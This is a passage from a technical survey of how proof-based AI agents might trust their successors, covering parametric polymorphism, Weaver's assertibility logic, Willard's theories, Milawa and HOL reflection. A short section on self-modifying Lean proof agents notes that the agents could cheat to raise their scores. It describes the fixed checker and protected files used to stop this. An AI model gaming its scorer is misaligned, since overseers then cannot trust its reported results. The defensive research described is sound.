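Suppose A2 builds A1 in step 1, A1 builds A0 in step 2, and A0 writes 2 and 6 in step 3. None of the agents knows the value of κ, but we can see how their proofs fit together by setting κ to 3.

| Agent and act | Steps that its own proof covers when κ = 3 | What A2's guarantee uses |
|---|---|---|
| A2 builds A1 | 1, 2 and 3 | The theorem with κ = 3, covering steps 1 to 3 |
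| A1 builds A0 | 2, 3 and 4 | The theorem with κ = 2, covering steps 2 and 3 |
| A0 writes 2 and 6 | 3, 4 and 5 | The theorem with κ = 1, covering step 3 |

A2 checks step 1 itself. For steps 2 and 3 it relies on A1's theorem, with κ lowered to 2. That theorem depends on a direct check of step 2 and on A0's theorem, with κ lowered to 1. A0 has proved directly that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so step 3 is safe. A2 only needs to know that A1 will not act without a suitable proof, and does not have to foresee any of these acts.

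When κ is 3, A2's guarantee would not cover a fourth generation that acted in step 4, because that generation's theorem would apply with κ = 0 and cover no steps. But A2's proof also holds when κ is 4, or a million. From outside the theory, we know that it holds for every number, so the registers are safe at every step.

This is why κ must stay unspecified. An agent with the axiom "κ = 3" would accept an act that scrambled the registers in step 4. An agent using plain Tκ rejects an act that would scramble them in step 1,000,000, because it must prove safety for κ steps and cannot rule out that κ is at least 1,000,000.

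Tκ still gives rise to a descending sequence of theories, much like T+3, T+2, T+1. Tκ with the added axiom "κ ≥ 3" proves that Tκ with "κ ≥ 2" is consistent, which in turn proves that Tκ with "κ ≥ 1" is consistent. Parametric polymorphism leaves the starting value unspecified. Not assuming κ > 0 also limits what the agent can prove. Tκ proves that if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, but it cannot drop the condition. In fact, every theorem of Tκ that does not mention κ is already a theorem of PA, since κ might be 0 and the new axioms would then add nothing. MIRI lists a separate note by Fallenstein on decreasing mathematical strength in one version of the construction.

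Some goals also cannot be written as safety for κ steps. For example, the goal "someone presses the button at some time" can still be achieved after any number of steps without a press.

*Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* began as an attempt to go further. The author had a variant of κ that agents could query through a black box, which allowed more general goals but brought back the button problem. These agents also believed that their line of successors would effectively end. The author tried to correct this belief by letting κ refer to infinite ordinals, but later withdrew the proof. The argument requires lowering κ by one, and an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor.

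### Four demands on self-trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that reasons about itself to be able to trust successors indefinitely, trust its own code, and accept a theorem from an identical prover it finds in the outside world. They also wanted its general beliefs to agree with what it believes, or expects to prove, about particular cases.

Both constructions provide indefinite trust, though parametric polymorphism does so only for goals that divide into steps. Herreshoff's theories fail on general beliefs because the agent accepts every instance ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2), and so on, but rejects "ψ(n) for every n". Tκ avoids this kind of conflict because its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers whatever the value of κ. However, an agent that uses Tκ and proves that it could establish φ for each number separately can conclude only that if κ > 0, then all numbers have φ.

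Herreshoff's agents, oddly, trust their replacements more than themselves. An agent that reasons in T−0 can approve a rewrite that makes it reason in T−1, but it cannot prove that its present program, left alone, will reach only true conclusions. An agent that uses Tκ can inspect its own program and conclude, if κ > 0, that the program's theorems are true with κ lowered by one. This is weaker than ordinary self-trust, but the theory the agent trusts is at least the same one it reasons in.

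Both constructions have more trouble with the outside prover. A T−0 agent cannot rely on theorems from another T−0 machine, although it could if the machine used T−1. A Tκ agent does better with plain arithmetic. If an identical machine announces that 2 and 6 are a correct pair, the agent can conclude that they are when κ > 0, and it needs no guarantee when κ is 0. But if the machine announces that writing this pair now is safe for κ steps, the agent can infer safety for only κ − 1 steps, one fewer than its criterion requires. With a successor, the passage of time makes up the missing step. Here both provers are reasoning about the present, so the agent remains one step short.

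Herreshoff's construction therefore meets only the demand for indefinite trust, while parametric polymorphism meets that demand and partly meets the other three. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded both as technical results that do not model a rational agent's beliefs. A rational agent has no reason to become certain that ZF is inconsistent just because it wants to build a successor. With κ, it is hard to say what the agent would even be believing, because κ does not measure anything in the world and no observation could reveal its value. A commenter on the *transfinite* post explained that agents using the original construction think they might be inconsistent after κ steps, but do not mind because they care about nothing after that point. Their designers would care, and can be reassured only because they reason outside the theory and know that κ can be as large as they like.

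The constructions are still useful as counterexamples to one possible reading of Löb's theorem, that agents in any consistent line of proof-based agents must eventually stop trusting their successors. According to material published by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that reviewed MIRI's research, parametric polymorphism later appeared in a peer-reviewed 2014 conference paper by Fallenstein and Soares, and researchers then used it in the theorem prover HOL.

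## Logics that can endorse their own reasoning

Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's constructions keep ordinary logic and add axioms about what later agents prove. Neither lets an agent simply believe what an identical machine proves. Other proposals change the logic or weaken what counts as endorsing one's own reasoning. The test for each is whether A1 can still use the weaker endorsement to justify building A0.

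### A machine that reports only that a proof exists

Nik Weaver discusses the problem of the identical machine in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. Suppose A1 builds an assistant that reasons in A1's own theory T but has no access to the registers. The assistant reports a proof of C(2, 6), the statement that 2 and 6 have sum 8 and product 12. If A1 had the proof itself, it would write the pair at once. But the report establishes only □C(2, 6), and A1 cannot in general infer φ from □φ. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. This is easy for C(2, 6), but another proof might have billions of lines.

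An obvious repair is to let A1 act on □φ whenever it may act on φ. This handles the assistant example, but not every similar case. A1 might prove "φ or □φ" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that T proves P(n) for each number n, without being able to prove "for every n, P(n)".

Ignoring the □s would be worse. PA proves Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Removing the references to provability turns this into "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false if PA is consistent.

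### Assertible sentences

Weaver adds a new predicate to the language. A sentence is assertible if it has a perfect rational justification, whether or not that justification is a proof in some particular formal theory. Since □φ already stands for provability, let Wφ mean "φ is assertible". The axioms for W are:

- "φ and ψ" is assertible if and only if both parts are, and "φ or ψ" if and only if at least one part is.
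- "For every n, P(n)" is assertible if and only if each P(n) is. "There is an n such that P(n)" is assertible if some P(n) is.
- If "if φ, then ψ" and φ are both assertible, so is ψ.
- If φ, then Wφ. Weaver calls this capture.

Weaver leaves out the reverse of capture, "if Wφ, then φ", which he calls release, because adopting it would mean trusting every justification at once, including those that use release. He also does not assume that every sentence containing W is either true or false.

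A sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows why the logic must drop release. If L is true, capture makes it assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. Under release, an assertible L would be true, so L would not be assertible. But that is equivalent to L, so L would also be true. Without release, the reasoning stops at "L is false", and no contradiction follows.

Löb's argument fails for the same reason. Capture and the "if … then" axiom give W all three properties that the standard proof of Löb's theorem uses, so the first six lines of that proof still work with W in place of □. Line 7 fails because it requires "if Wφ, then φ".

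One more axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible, and capture makes the new axiom assertible too. The rule of inference preserves assertibility, so the enlarged theory can show, line by line, that every sentence in any of its proofs is assertible. It therefore proves "if □φ, then Wφ" for all φ at once, where □ now means provability in the enlarged theory. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

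To make this useful, Weaver adds a rule that Wφ licenses any act that φ would license. A1 can now believe its assistant, because □C(2, 6) implies WC(2, 6). "φ or □φ" also implies Wφ, whichever half is true. If T proves P(n) for each n, then each P(n) is assertible, and so is "for every n, P(n)".

Weaver proves that if the original theory T is sound, the enlarged theory never proves Wφ, WWφ or any formula with more W's in front of φ when φ is a false arithmetical sentence. An agent that follows his rule will therefore write only correct pairs. But this proof is carried out outside the enlarged theory. The axioms for W are also satisfied if every sentence is assertible, even 0 = 1, so a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove that even one sentence is not assertible.

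The rule also makes soundness more important. If T is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", T never proves that a wrong pair is correct. But the enlarged theory proves W(0 = 1), which implies WC(1, 1), so an agent that followed Weaver's rule could write 1 and 1 and lose $1,000.

### Why a successor is harder than an assistant

A1 has to accept only the verdicts its assistant has announced, but it has to accept in advance every verdict a successor might act on. Weaver's rule still lets A1 approve some successors. If A0 writes a pair (m, n) only after proving C(m, n) itself, A1 can conclude that WC(m, n) holds for whatever pair A0 writes, which is enough to license building A0.

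However, this A0 does not follow Weaver's rule, which would also let it act on WC(m, n), WWC(m, n) and so on. If it did, A1 could conclude only that C(m, n) is assertible some unknown number of times over, but A1's own criterion requires a particular number. Löb's theorem rules out any argument that would supply one. Suppose the theory proved that any pair A0 might write is correct with, say, five Ws in front. Since A0 may write (1, 1) once it has a proof of WWWWWC(1, 1), the theory would prove "if □WWWWWC(1, 1), then WWWWWC(1, 1)". By Löb's theorem it would then prove WWWWWC(1, 1), which Weaver's guarantee excludes. A1 can approve a successor that accepts at most five Ws, and that successor can approve one that accepts at most four, so the chain of approvals is again finite.

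Weaver avoids the countdown with unspecified numbers, as parametric polymorphism does with κ. He introduces an endless list κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with each number one larger than the next. The agent in generation i may act only if it proves that the act makes G assertible κᵢ times over. The parent in generation 1 then argues:

1. The successor will act only on a proof that its act makes G assertible κ₂ times over.
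2. Whatever the theory proves is assertible, which adds one W.
3. So G is assertible κ₂ + 1 times over, which is κ₁ times, as the parent's criterion requires.

Weaver also assumes that the successor will do something, and suggests counting a failed search as an acceptable outcome. Every generation can use the same theory and the same argument. Ordinary whole numbers cannot go down by one forever, but they can do so for any finite number of steps, so the axioms about κ do not introduce a contradiction. Weaver admits that the solution is nonstandard, and doubts that a standard one exists for the problem as posed.

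This construction licenses building A0, but it fails the button test. Each version knows that the next one will either press the button or have a proof that a later press is assertible κᵢ₊₁ times over. In both cases a press is assertible κᵢ times over, so each version may wait, and no version ever presses the button.

Weaver's less demanding option is to let the second agent, A0, think but not act. A0 would look for correct pairs and report them, and A1 would write them. Because A0 never acts, it is an assistant rather than a full successor, and Weaver's rule already handles assistants. This also improves on having a fixed verifier check every proof, because A1 can act on a report without reading the proof.

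### Arithmetic without guaranteed sums and products

The computer scientist Dan Willard looked for theories weak enough to escape Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It is easy to add the axiom "no contradiction follows from these axioms, including this one" to a theory, but adding it to PA makes the result inconsistent. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard (2001) constructed theories that remain consistent when such an axiom is added.

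His theories use subtraction and division, whose results are never larger than their inputs. They can express x + y = z as z − x = y, with a condition to rule out negative results. Some of the theories do not prove that every two numbers have a sum, and none proves that every two numbers have a product. They still prove a translated version of every PA theorem that a property holds for all numbers, provided a bounded calculation can check the property for each number.

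The theory ISREF(A), where A can be PA, also has axioms of self-trust. Roughly, if ISREF(A) proves φ using only constants smaller than x, then φ is true when its variables range only over numbers smaller than x. We can see why these axioms are safe by imagining a world in which the numbers stop at i. The ordinary axioms remain true there, because subtraction and division never lead to a number above i. If a proof's conclusion were false in such a world, one of the self-trust axioms it used would be false there too. That axiom could be false only if some other proof had a false conclusion in a still smaller world. The worlds cannot keep getting smaller forever, so no proof has a false conclusion in any of them.

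An axiom that every number has a next number would invalidate this argument, since it is false in a world that stops at i. Willard (2018), in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program*, also credits Robert Solovay, building on work by Pavel Pudlák and others, with showing that a theory with this axiom cannot prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs. Some theories that guarantee that any two numbers have a sum can still prove their own consistency for semantic tableaux, a more restrictive method that assumes the opposite of a claim and breaks it into parts until every case is contradictory.

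| What the theory proves always exists | What it can prove about its own consistency |
|---|---|
| None of x + 1, x + y and x × y | In some cases, that ordinary proofs never reach a contradiction |
| x + 1 and x + y | In some cases, that semantic tableaux never do |
| x + 1, x + y and x × y | Usually neither |

This would limit an agent's everyday reasoning. With ISREF(A), it could not prove that a counter can always go up by one, or that every moment has a next moment. With a theory that guarantees sums, it could prove both, but it would have no assurance about ordinary proofs, in which a reasoner establishes a result once and then builds on it. It could not prove in either theory that a multiplication program returns an answer for every input.

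Willard argues that practical problems such as global warming do not require short proofs that numbers like 2^(2^100) exist. This is a fair point about calculations on real hardware, where every register has a largest value, but it is less convincing for a parent agent that has to reason about successors with more memory than its own.

In the two-register example, ISREF(PA) gives A1 the conditionals that the Löbian obstacle had blocked. It proves "if this theory proves C(m, n), then C(m, n)" for each particular pair, including 1 and 1. Each axiom covers only one sentence, so with eight-bit registers A1 would need 65,536 of these conditionals. That is tedious, but A1 does not have to predict which pair A0 will write, and A0 can use the same theory.

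A goal such as "the registers never hold a wrong pair" is harder. If A0 proves it, A1 can conclude only that the registers are safe at every step that has at least two more steps after it. Every step does have two more after it, but the theory cannot prove this. Willard announces a theorem that no consistent theory of this kind can prove, without some such restriction, that all its own "for all numbers" theorems are true. So A1 can approve an exact copy when a finite calculation settles whether each act was right, but not when its criterion requires unrestricted proof that something will never happen.

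Willard (2012), in *An Unusual Reflection Principle for Self Justifying Logics*, offers a different compromise for "never" goals. When the theory proves such a goal, it can conclude that a rewritten version is true. The two versions are equivalent, but the theory cannot prove this. A1 would therefore know that its successor achieves the rewritten goal but would still lack a proof that it achieves G.

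### Knowledge and belief without introspection

Philosophers and computer scientists often model agents with logics of knowledge and belief instead of arithmetic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that many of these logics satisfy the three conditions behind Löb's theorem. For knowledge, the conditions are that an agent knows every theorem of the logic, knows ψ whenever it knows both φ and "if φ, then ψ", and knows that it knows φ whenever it knows φ (positive introspection).

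Löb's theorem also needs a self-referential sentence, such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 3". Logics of knowledge usually leave such sentences out, but people understand them, and Ahrenbach argues that an advanced artificial agent would too.

Once self-referential sentences are allowed, S5, the most common logic of knowledge, fails. It has an axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows this axiom. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every sentence, including false ones. Jaakko Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, fails in the same way. KD45, the standard logic of belief, has a weaker axiom, that an agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom too, so by Löb's theorem it believes a contradiction.

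Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics that both drop positive introspection for knowledge and belief. In one, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. In the other, which is weaker, an agent believes φ only if it does not know that it fails to know φ. Both logics keep the axiom that knowledge is true and still require agents to know every theorem.

If an agent knows only truths and knows everything the logic proves, adding self-referential sentences can produce a contradiction. One such sentence, φ, is equivalent to "the agent does not know φ". If the agent knew φ, φ would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know φ, which makes φ true. The logic has proved φ, so the agent must know it, which is a contradiction. This argument, familiar from Richard Montague's work in the 1960s, does not use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's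 models show that Löb's theorem does not follow from his axioms alone, but they contain no self-referential sentences, so they do not rule out this contradiction. The part of each logic that deals only with belief avoids the contradiction, because beliefs do not have to be true.

Even the belief part does not help A1 much. A proof-based agent can look up what it has proved, whereas a person may believe something without noticing. Positive introspection follows from the ability of the agent's theory to reason about such checks. A1 relies on the same ability when it reads A0's program and concludes that A0 acts only on proofs. An agent without this ability would avoid Löb's theorem but would also find it hard to analyse a successor.

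The axiom that knowledge is true does not supply the missing step. It lets A1 conclude that whatever A0 knows is true, but A1 can learn from A0's program only what A0 will prove or believe. To establish that A0 knows C(m, n), A1 would first have to show that C(m, n) is true. So A1 cannot justify building A0 in either logic.

### Consistency as an endless list

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) objects to the sentence usually used to express consistency, "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1". PA's axioms also hold in structures with extra numbers, and the sentence is false in some of these, although no extra number stands for a real proof. Artemov therefore considers the sentence stronger than consistency. He replaces it with an infinite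 list of sentences, or scheme: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not, 2 does not, and so on.

To prove a scheme, Artemov requires a selector, a program that takes a number n and outputs a PA proof of the scheme's nth statement. PA must also prove that the selector always works. His selector examines the proof that n codes and finds a limit on how complicated its sentences are. PA cannot define truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed limit. The selector uses the definition for that limit to show that every line of the proof is true, so 0 = 1, which is false, cannot be one of the lines.

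Artemov concludes that PA proves its own consistency and that this removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying AI. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) extends Artemov's method to the set theory ZF and many other theories.

In 2019 the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck objected to a simpler version, in which a theory only has to prove that each statement in the list has a proof. A weak theory of arithmetic can prove this even about PA with the extra axiom 0 = 1. If n does not code a contradiction, a calculation shows that it does not. If n does, then PA with the extra axiom proves everything, including that n does not code a contradiction. Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that this was not his proposal. His later paper also requires a genuine mathematical argument behind the selector, which excludes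 Heck's example. He grants that this takes an informal judgement, but argues that Gödel's theorem also needs one, about which sentence expresses consistency.

A different reply is more relevant to A1. PA proves that for every n, the selector outputs a proof that n does not code a contradiction. To conclude that no n codes a contradiction, PA would also have to prove that the conclusions of all those proofs are true. It can prove the conclusion for any particular n by computing the selector's output and using that proof, but it cannot do this for every n in advance. As Grobner puts it, a selector proof does not provide "a general passage from provability to truth".

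Artemov counts Goodstein's theorem among the things PA can prove with a selector, but an agent that reasons in PA still could not prove that the program following Goodstein sequences stops on every input.

A1 is in the same position when it considers building A0. Before building A0, A1 knows only that there will be a proof that whichever pair A0 writes is correct. If A1 instead waits to check A0's proof and then decides whether to write the pair, A0 is an assistant again.

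A1 could loosen its criterion by one step and accept a guarantee that every act has a proof. But it could not then approve a successor that uses the same loosened criterion.

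## Proof checkers that verify improved versions of themselves

Milawa is a theorem prover, a program that helps people find formal proofs and checks them. It starts with a very simple proof checker and replaces it with more capable ones, ten times in all, checking a proof about each new checker before switching to it. Jared Davis built Milawa for his doctorate, and *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (Davis 2009) explains the design. A prover that can handle proofs about real hardware needs elaborate shortcuts, and a bug in one of them can let it accept a "proof" of something false. Some provers avoid this by writing out every elementary step, which can be slow. Davis wanted to establish in advance that the shortcuts were safe. He thought using a prover to vouch for itself would convince nobody, like asking someone "Do you ever lie?", so he had a much simpler program check the argument.

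### Eleven levels

Davis calls the simplest checker Level 1. It is about 800 lines of Lisp, and people can judge whether it is correct by reading it. It accepts only the most basic steps. For example, it has no rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A". The user has to add the line "not A, or A", which is always true, and then apply the cut rule, which combines "A or B" with "not A, or C" to give "B or C". With A in place of C, the result is "B or A".

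Level 2 accepts this swap as a single step, along with 25 other shortcuts. Milawa's kernel, the small program that manages the checker, will not switch to Level 2 until the user has proved a statement that Davis calls the fidelity claim:

for every x, if Level 2 accepts x as a proof, then some Level 1 proof has the same conclusion.

For the swap, Davis wrote a function that takes a proof of "A or B" and adds the Level 1 steps described above. He then proved that the result is always a valid Level 1 proof of "B or A". Doing the same for every shortcut establishes the fidelity claim. The approval follows the Vingean principle because nobody has to list the proofs that Level 2 will later accept.

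Level 2 then checks the fidelity claim for Level 3, Level 3 checks the claim for Level 4, and so on up to Level 11, which can carry out a sequence of proof-finding strategies in one step. Every claim compares the new level with Level 1, so the standard stays the same throughout.

Davis needed the levels in between because a Level 1 proof about Level 11 would have been too large to build. The fidelity claim for Level 2 alone took 4,188 theorems and 1.7 gigabytes of proof files. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) use one theorem about how Milawa evaluates expressions to show how much the later levels help. They measure each proof in conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

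| Level | What it adds | Size of the proof (million conses) | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Basic logical shortcuts | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 89 minutes |
| 7 | Splitting a goal into cases | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 9 | Rewriting expressions with known equations | 129 | 7 minutes |
| 11 | All remaining strategies | 27 | 3 minutes |

An attempt to build the Level 1 proof failed after taking up more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

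Level 11 itself found the fidelity proofs, before anyone had reason to trust it. Davis then translated its proof about each level into steps that the level below could check, so accepting the proofs didn't require trusting Level 11.

### Where Milawa goes from proof to truth

Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if T proves φ, then φ". The fidelity claim is instead "if Level 2 accepts a proof of φ, then Level 1 can prove φ", and both halves are about which proofs exist. In the two-register problem, it would imply that if Level 2 ever proved that 1 and 1 have sum 8 and product 12, Level 1 could prove it too, which is harmless because it does not imply that the sum is 8.

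Milawa goes from proof to truth in its program, not in its logic. After the switch, when Level 2 accepts a proof of φ, the kernel records φ as a theorem, although the acceptance establishes only that a Level 1 proof of φ exists. Davis built this step into the kernel as a rule. This rule resembles the two-clause criterion, which lets an agent replace its own program if the new program will act only on proofs in T.

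The rule also keeps layers of provability from building up, as they do when an agent loosens its criterion by one step. Milawa's kernel removes the extra layer whenever it records a theorem, so Level 11 works in the same theory as Level 1, and a billion more levels could too.

But the rule is safe only if what the theory proves about which proofs exist is true. Suppose a checker used the same rule but reasoned in PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, so is this theory, but it proves that PA can prove anything, and therefore that its own Level 1 can too. The theory would then prove the fidelity claim even for a checker that accepted every statement, and the kernel would install that checker. So someone outside the system has to establish that Level 1's logic is sound. Davis did this with an ordinary mathematical proof, written for people to read.

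### A proof that reaches the machine code

Davis and Myreen later used a separate prover, HOL4, to produce a machine-checked proof that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows this logic, and that Jitawa, a Lisp system written for Milawa, runs the kernel correctly on a model of an x86 processor. HOL4 uses higher-order logic, which allows general statements about properties and functions as well as about objects such as numbers. Together, these results show that Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems, whatever input it receives. The proof also covers the switches, since it shows that any checker that passes the kernel's test accepts only what Milawa's logic can derive.

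A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy this theorem too. Davis and Myreen ruled that out by running Milawa through all its levels on Jitawa, which took five days. Their work also uncovered two small bugs in the kernel. They see no way to use either to derive a false theorem, but both appear in Davis's dissertation, where careful readers had missed them.

HOL can prove Milawa sound because HOL is a stronger logic, just as T+1 can prove T sound. Anyone who relies on this proof therefore has to trust HOL4. They also have to trust the processor model, the operating system and the definitions in the theorem, much as seL4's users do.

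### Higher-order logic inside itself

HOL cannot prove its own soundness, but John Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) gives two proofs that come close. The first uses HOL with an added axiom to prove ordinary HOL consistent. The second uses ordinary HOL to prove the consistency of HOL without one of its axioms.

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, wanted to go beyond consistency. For a given statement φ, they wanted HOL4 to prove "if HOL proves φ, then φ". They call the logic in which HOL4 works outer HOL. Inner HOL is a description, written in outer HOL, of the same logic's formulas and proofs. Their argument has three steps:

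1. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in every model of inner HOL. A model assigns sets to the logic's symbols in a way that makes its axioms true.
2. One of these models is a copy of outer HOL. In this model, for example, the inner symbol for 5 stands for a set that represents the outer number 5.
3. In the copy, φ is true exactly when φ holds in outer HOL, so φ holds.

The first step uses a theorem from *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues. The other two use about 1,800 lines of new code that builds the copy and proves that it matches outer HOL on the statement in question. The code can do this even if φ is false, because the theorem it produces is only a conditional.

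The copy needs a very large universe of sets, and outer HOL cannot prove that one exists. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an infinite size, larger than that of the whole numbers, that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. If such a cardinal exists, there is a universe in which the usual axioms of set theory hold. The assumption is stronger than the argument needs, but set theorists have studied it thoroughly.

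Only outer HOL may use this assumption, so a stronger theory is again used to justify trust in a weaker one. If A1 reasoned in outer HOL, it could approve a successor that reasoned in ordinary HOL, but that successor could not approve one that also reasoned in ordinary HOL.

### Model polymorphism

To remove this limit, Fallenstein and Kumar consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. If updates cannot change the replacement mechanism, a single proof that the mechanism accepts only sound proofs is enough. This is the case for Milawa, where a switch changes the proof checker but not the rule for switching. If an update can also change the replacement mechanism, each version needs a way to justify trusting the next.

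Their solution, model polymorphism, counts cardinals in much the same way that Fallenstein's earlier construction counts down from κ. A system is safe for t updates if it and the versions it permits behave safely through t replacements. The first system, v₀, installs a new version v only if ordinary HOL proves:

for every t, if there are t nested strongly inaccessible cardinals, then v is safe for t updates.

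"Nested" means that each is larger than the one before. The argument for trusting v₀ is then:

1. Suppose there are t + 1 nested cardinals. The largest provides a model of HOL that contains the other t.
2. The statement that HOL proved about v is true in this model, so v is safe for t updates.
3. Installing v takes one update, so v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates.

A direct proof about v₀'s own behaviour covers the case of no updates. So for every t, if there are t nested cardinals, v₀ is safe for t updates. v₀ requires HOL to prove this same statement about v, so v can use the same argument for its own successor. Trusting a proof uses up one cardinal, but v also has one fewer update to cover, so the remaining cardinals are enough.

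If there were only five of these cardinals, the guarantee would stop after five updates. HOL cannot prove that any exist, so the system's designers have to assume there are enough for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a Mahlo cardinal would provide them, though its existence is a much stronger assumption.

As with the registers, the designers can trust that the file is safe as long as the assumption about these enormous sets is consistent, because a finite calculation would reveal an overwritten file.

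### The unfinished Botworld agent

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that all this was built in a real prover because researchers who studied only the theory might misjudge where the engineering difficulties lay. The most important difficulty that the theory had not made obvious was that HOL lets one definition apply to many types of object, and each use at a different type can need its own interpretation in the copy.

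The 2015 software proved reflection theorems but included no agent that used them. Kumar and Fallenstein planned to build one in Botworld, a simulated grid that MIRI had designed for studying agents that modify themselves. Robots in Botworld can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram other robots. The planned agent would consist of a suggester and a verifier, with a default command for when a proof failed. Its task would be to turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same general design.

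The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a recommended grant of $36,750 for the project. In slides with the same title, Kumar and Fallenstein (2017) reported that they had a formal description of Botworld, a design for the agent and part of the proof that the design was correct. They estimated that the rest would take four person-years, in addition to the more than 25 that had already gone into the tools they were using.

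Much of the difficulty came from the agent having to reason about a world that contained it. The suggester's proofs needed their own copies of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for model polymorphism, all defined in inner HOL. The 2015 software slowed down disproportionately as the number of definitions grew. Kumar and Fallenstein also had to paste the suggester's code into the agent's program, because running separate code from inside a verified program was still a research problem.

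### What provers can now establish about themselves

The project's verified HOL checker, Candle, was also unfinished in 2017. *Candle* (2025) describes the completed system, a version of HOL Light with a proof, extending to the machine code, that every fact it exports is valid in higher-order logic. Candle can also compile and run new code at runtime, which addresses one of the Botworld project's problems. Its soundness proof still assumes a universe of sets that HOL cannot prove to exist.

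Rocq, called Coq until 2025, is a widely used prover. The MetaRocq project describes Rocq's logic in Rocq itself and includes a checker that is proved to follow this logic for a large part of the language. The proof assumes that every computation in the logic eventually finishes. This assumption implies that the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Rocq cannot prove it unless the logic is inconsistent.

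Mario Carneiro's Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. When Carneiro introduced it in 2024, he had only begun to prove that it follows Lean's rules. Even a complete proof would not show that the rules are consistent. Carneiro had proved their consistency separately, using set theory with infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. So a prover can verify that its checker follows the rules, but the reasons to trust those rules have to come from outside its own system.

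### Agents that can rewrite everything except the checker

An agent can also improve itself while its checker stays the same. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) describes agents that use a language model to write Lean proofs and to rewrite their own code. The agents can change their prompts, tools and method of searching for proofs, but not Lean or the program that runs it and keeps the score.

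This division matters because the agents write code that runs close to the scoring system and could raise their scores by cheating. The fixed program therefore ignores an agent's report of success and rechecks each proof against the original theorem. It rejects proofs with gaps and any commands that could substitute an easier theorem. It also runs the agent's code in a separate process and undoes or rejects changes to protected files.

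The first agent solved 31 of 244 competition problems that the researchers had kept out of its training, with one attempt at each. After 15 generations, the best agent solved 110. Most of the successful changes were practical, such as confirming that a Lean theorem existed before citing it and using Lean's error messages to repair a failed proof. The researchers ran the experiment only once. The best agent was still far behind Goedel-Architect, which used a hand-designed method and a different language model and solved 99.2 per cent of the same problems.

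Rewriting could make an agent worse. One ninth-generation agent solved only 29 of the problems, fewer than the original. Agents did not have to prove anything about a rewrite before making it, because versions were kept or discarded based on test results. The fixed checker ensured only that a bad rewrite could not cause a false proof to be counted as a success.

### How much self-improvement the easier claim covers

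Milawa requires each new checker to be conservative, which means that it accepts only what the original could have proved. To show this, Davis only had to translate each new kind of step into old ones. Soundness, meaning that everything the checker accepts is true, is harder to establish because it also requires showing that the old steps lead only to truths. A consistent theory cannot fully prove this about itself.

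Conservativity covers any change that makes proofs shorter or faster to check, and the Milawa figures show that such changes can make a large difference. Harrison was more sceptical. According to Fallenstein and Kumar, his survey *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (1995) found no case in which verifying a shortcut made an otherwise infeasible method of proof feasible, although it could save a lot of time. Milawa's failed Level 1 proof is only weak evidence against him, because Milawa has to store every step of a proof, whereas provers like HOL Light can discard steps once they have checked them. Fallenstein and Kumar mention a stronger example, the formal proof of the four-colour theorem, in which verified shortcuts were instrumental.

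A conservative checker can also be useless. Davis and Myreen point out that Milawa could safely install a checker that accepted no proofs. The fidelity claim protects against false theorems but does not measure a checker's ability, so a self-improving agent would need another way to choose between the checkers it could safely install.

Conservative changes cannot strengthen the axioms. If Level 1 reasoned in PA, no later level could prove Goodstein's theorem, however fast it became. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest an extensible version of HOL that would accept a new checker after a proof that it is sound, even if it can prove more than the old one, but they leave this for future work. It would need assumptions like those behind model polymorphism, because the prover would have to infer that statements provable in its logic are true.

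Conservativity is also not enough for A1 to build A0. The Löbian obstacle would arise even if A0 were an exact copy of A1, which is trivially conservative. Milawa's kernel avoids the obstacle because a rule lets it accept whatever an approved checker accepts. A1 would need a similar rule for actions in the outside world, and its designers would have to justify that rule themselves.

Calling a change conservative also requires a fixed set of conclusions that the old version could have reached in principle. This notion has no obvious equivalent for an agent that reasons with probabilities, because a better successor may reach different estimates from the same evidence.

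## Probabilistic reasoners that trust their later beliefs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's verifier can safely accept proofs from an untrusted suggester, but it could not safely accept probable conclusions, because a single new fact can overturn them.

### A good bet that comes up only when it loses

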